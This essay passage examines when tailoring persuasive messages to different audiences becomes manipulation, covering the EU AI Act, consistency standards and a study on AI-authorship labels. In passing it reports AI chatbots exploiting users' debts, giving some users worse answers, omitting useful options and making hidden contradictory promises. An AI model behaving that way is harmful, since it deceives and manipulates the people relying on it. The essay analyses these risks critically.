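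This law regulates how advertisers select their audiences but doesn't require their messages to be consistent. A party can still deliver different leaflets to two streets, or write one advertisement for a farming magazine and another for a cycling magazine. A chatbot's answer to a voter's question isn't normally an advertisement.

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

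But both bans apply only when the system materially distorts someone's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that exploits people's debts to sell them ruinous loans could qualify. The bus lane letter that hides the loss of parking from shop owners probably wouldn't, because it would be hard to show that one letter caused significant harm.

### The case for tailoring

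Readers differ in what they can understand, so a leaflet worded the same way for a pharmacist and a 14-year-old would fail one of them. Critics can answer that simplifying often removes content, and that models have given some less educated users worse answers instead of plainer ones. This is a good reason to check the simple version against the full one, but not to give both readers the same text.

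Readers also differ in what they need to know, and many will stop before the end of a long text. But the writer, not the reader, decides what is relevant. Wang and colleagues found that models with a user's profile left out many options that would have been useful to that user. A writer can reduce this risk by ordering content by relevance instead of cutting it. The shop owners' letter can start with deliveries and parking and put the rest of the plan below, so that the reader decides where to stop.

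A third argument for varying content by audience is that people already do it. Teachers, doctors and union organizers adapt what they say to their listeners, and this isn't usually considered manipulation. If assistants refused to help, a party could still pay consultants to tailor its messages, while a tenants' group with only a chatbot would lose that help. The usual reply is that the effort required used to limit the practice somewhat. A speechwriter would need weeks to write fifty incompatible letters, and a colleague might object. A model removes both obstacles, although it could also compare the letters and list the contradictions.

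Both sides can cite the finding that tailoring usually adds little persuasion. If the gain is small, fears that campaigns will use tailoring to control voters are exaggerated for now, but campaigns also lose little when an assistant refuses to tailor text. The finding matters less to arguments about comprehension and honesty. A teenager benefits from a leaflet she can understand even if it doesn't change her mind, and a false promise wrongs a tenant who relied on it, however he would have voted without it.

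### The case against it

A campaign that writes separately to each group can promise them incompatible things. Defenders of tailoring blame the promises, not the tailoring, and point out that a campaign can do the same with one vague slogan. Drivers and cyclists can each hear what they want in "A fair deal on parking". But the slogan is public, so a reporter can ask the candidate what it means. If the campaign sends separate letters, nobody may know that the promises conflict.

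Tailoring also lets a writer appeal to a particular person's fears, but some fear is appropriate. A flood warning should worry people in basement apartments more than people on the tenth floor, who are in less danger. The objection is strongest when the fear is out of proportion to the risk or unrelated to the subject, as in OpenAI's example, where the neighbor's insecurities have no bearing on the mayor's record.

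Selective omission is harder to defend. A writer can justify leaving out facts that a group doesn't need, but a persuader has an incentive to leave out the facts the group would most like to know, because readers could use them to say no.

The last of the four objections, and the one with the least complete answer, is that private messages escape public scrutiny. When a candidate gives one speech, opponents can answer it and journalists can check it. A campaign can restore some of that scrutiny by publishing every version of a letter. Publication works less well for chatbots, which may hold 20,000 different conversations that nobody wrote in advance. The campaign could release its instructions to the chatbot and a random sample of transcripts with names removed. That would expose a general pattern of deception but could easily miss a false promise made to a few dozen people.

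### Two standards and three texts

Developers and writers need a way to tell acceptable from unacceptable tailoring. One possible standard is that every version must contain the same material claims. Another is that the writer must be willing to let each audience read the versions written for the others. The second standard resembles the test for manipulation in Claude's constitution.

Suppose a vaccine cuts hospital admissions from 10 to 4 per 1,000 among people over 65, and from 1 to 0.4 per 1,000 among people under 30. A clinic writes a leaflet for each group and claims in both that the vaccine "cuts hospital admissions by 60%". This claim is true for both groups, and the leaflets meet the shared-claims standard. But the vaccine prevents 6 admissions per 1,000 older people and only 0.6 per 1,000 younger people, and a young reader couldn't learn this from the leaflet.

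Giving each group its own figures would be more informative, but under a strict shared-claims standard both leaflets would have to include both sets, which would add only one sentence here. If the clinic also had to include every caveat about pregnancy, allergies and immune disorders in every leaflet, few people would finish reading. The clinic could include only what is material to each group, but it would then be deciding what each group needs, which the standard was supposed to constrain.

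The open-versions standard works well for the figures, since the clinic would be willing to show either leaflet to anyone. It fails if both leaflets leave out a common side effect. Neither group has been told about it, so the clinic's willingness to share both leaflets doesn't show that they are complete.

In a letter to bus passengers, a candidate for mayor promises that the Mill Street lane will open by spring. In a letter to shop owners, she promises that no parking will be removed until they have agreed on a replacement. Under the shared-claims standard, both letters would include both promises, and readers would ask what happens if the shop owners haven't agreed by spring.

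Suppose she also writes to older residents. Their letter makes the same claims and promises, but opens by asking them to imagine lying injured at an unlit bus stop while nobody comes. The scene makes no claim about the plan, so the letter passes a check for shared claims despite the added emotional pressure. The check can also miss a difference in detail, if one group reads that the lane "will affect some parking" and another reads that it will remove 40 of 100 spaces. The AI judge in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* addresses a similar problem by limiting the score of any answer that makes confident claims without specific evidence, such as names, dates or figures.

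The candidate might be embarrassed if a younger neighbor read the letter about the bus stop, and the open-versions standard would then rule the letter out. But the standard works only if she can be embarrassed. A politician who attacks one group to please another may want both groups to read the attack, in which case the standard would not rule it out.

A charity that runs eye clinics might write to churchgoers about the duty to care for the sick, and to business owners about the cost per patient. Even if both letters give the same accurate account of its work, the charity might not want to swap them, because some business owners would find the religious language off-putting. Taken literally, the open-versions standard would rule out this honest moral reframing. The standard works better if the writer asks whether the other audience would feel deceived, not whether they would like the style.

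Suppose the churchgoers' letter also includes the true story of a girl who regained her sight. A strict shared-claims standard would exclude the story because it adds a claim the other letter lacks, even though it does no harm if her recovery was typical. If only one patient in 500 recovers that well, the story is misleading, and including it in both letters would satisfy the standard but mislead both audiences.

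The two standards have different gaps, so a writer who uses both will catch more problems. A workable combination would include in every version the promises, costs, risks and main caveats that anyone would need in order to object. The writer could then vary the order, examples, reading level and appeals to values, and check whether the other audiences would feel deceived by each version. Neither standard covers whether the shared content is true, so the writer has to check that separately.

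An assistant can apply this only to the information it has. A campaign can request its letters in separate conversations or withhold the facts that would expose a contradiction. A model also has no reputation to protect, so asking whether it would be willing to publish makes little sense. It could instead simulate the other audience's reaction, as Li and colleagues did with news previews, though small models do this unreliably.

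A modest default would still help. When someone asks for the shop owners' version, the assistant could mention the lost parking and tell the user why. The user could delete the sentence, but would know what they were leaving out. This wouldn't stop a determined deceiver, but it would help the officer who asked for a short, friendly letter and never noticed that it omitted the parking.

### Whether labels help

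Labels that identify text as AI-generated are popular with lawmakers because they don't change the text itself. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

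The messages changed support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than 90% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. People's political party, age and experience with AI made no clear difference to this result.

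The word "expert" in the label may have affected the result. Describing the author as an expert AI model could increase some readers' trust and reduce others', and a plain "written by AI" label might work differently. The experiment also can't rule out a small effect, but its main result fits the earlier evidence that warning people about tailoring makes little difference.

Labelling a text as AI-generated probably does little to help readers resist persuasion. A shop owner who learns that a model wrote the letter about the bus lane learns nothing more about the 40 parking spaces. A label can still be worth having, since people may want to know whether they are reading a machine's work.

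A more useful label would state who the letter was written for and where to find the other versions. Few shop owners would look them up, but a local reporter or a rival candidate might, and either could make the contradiction public.
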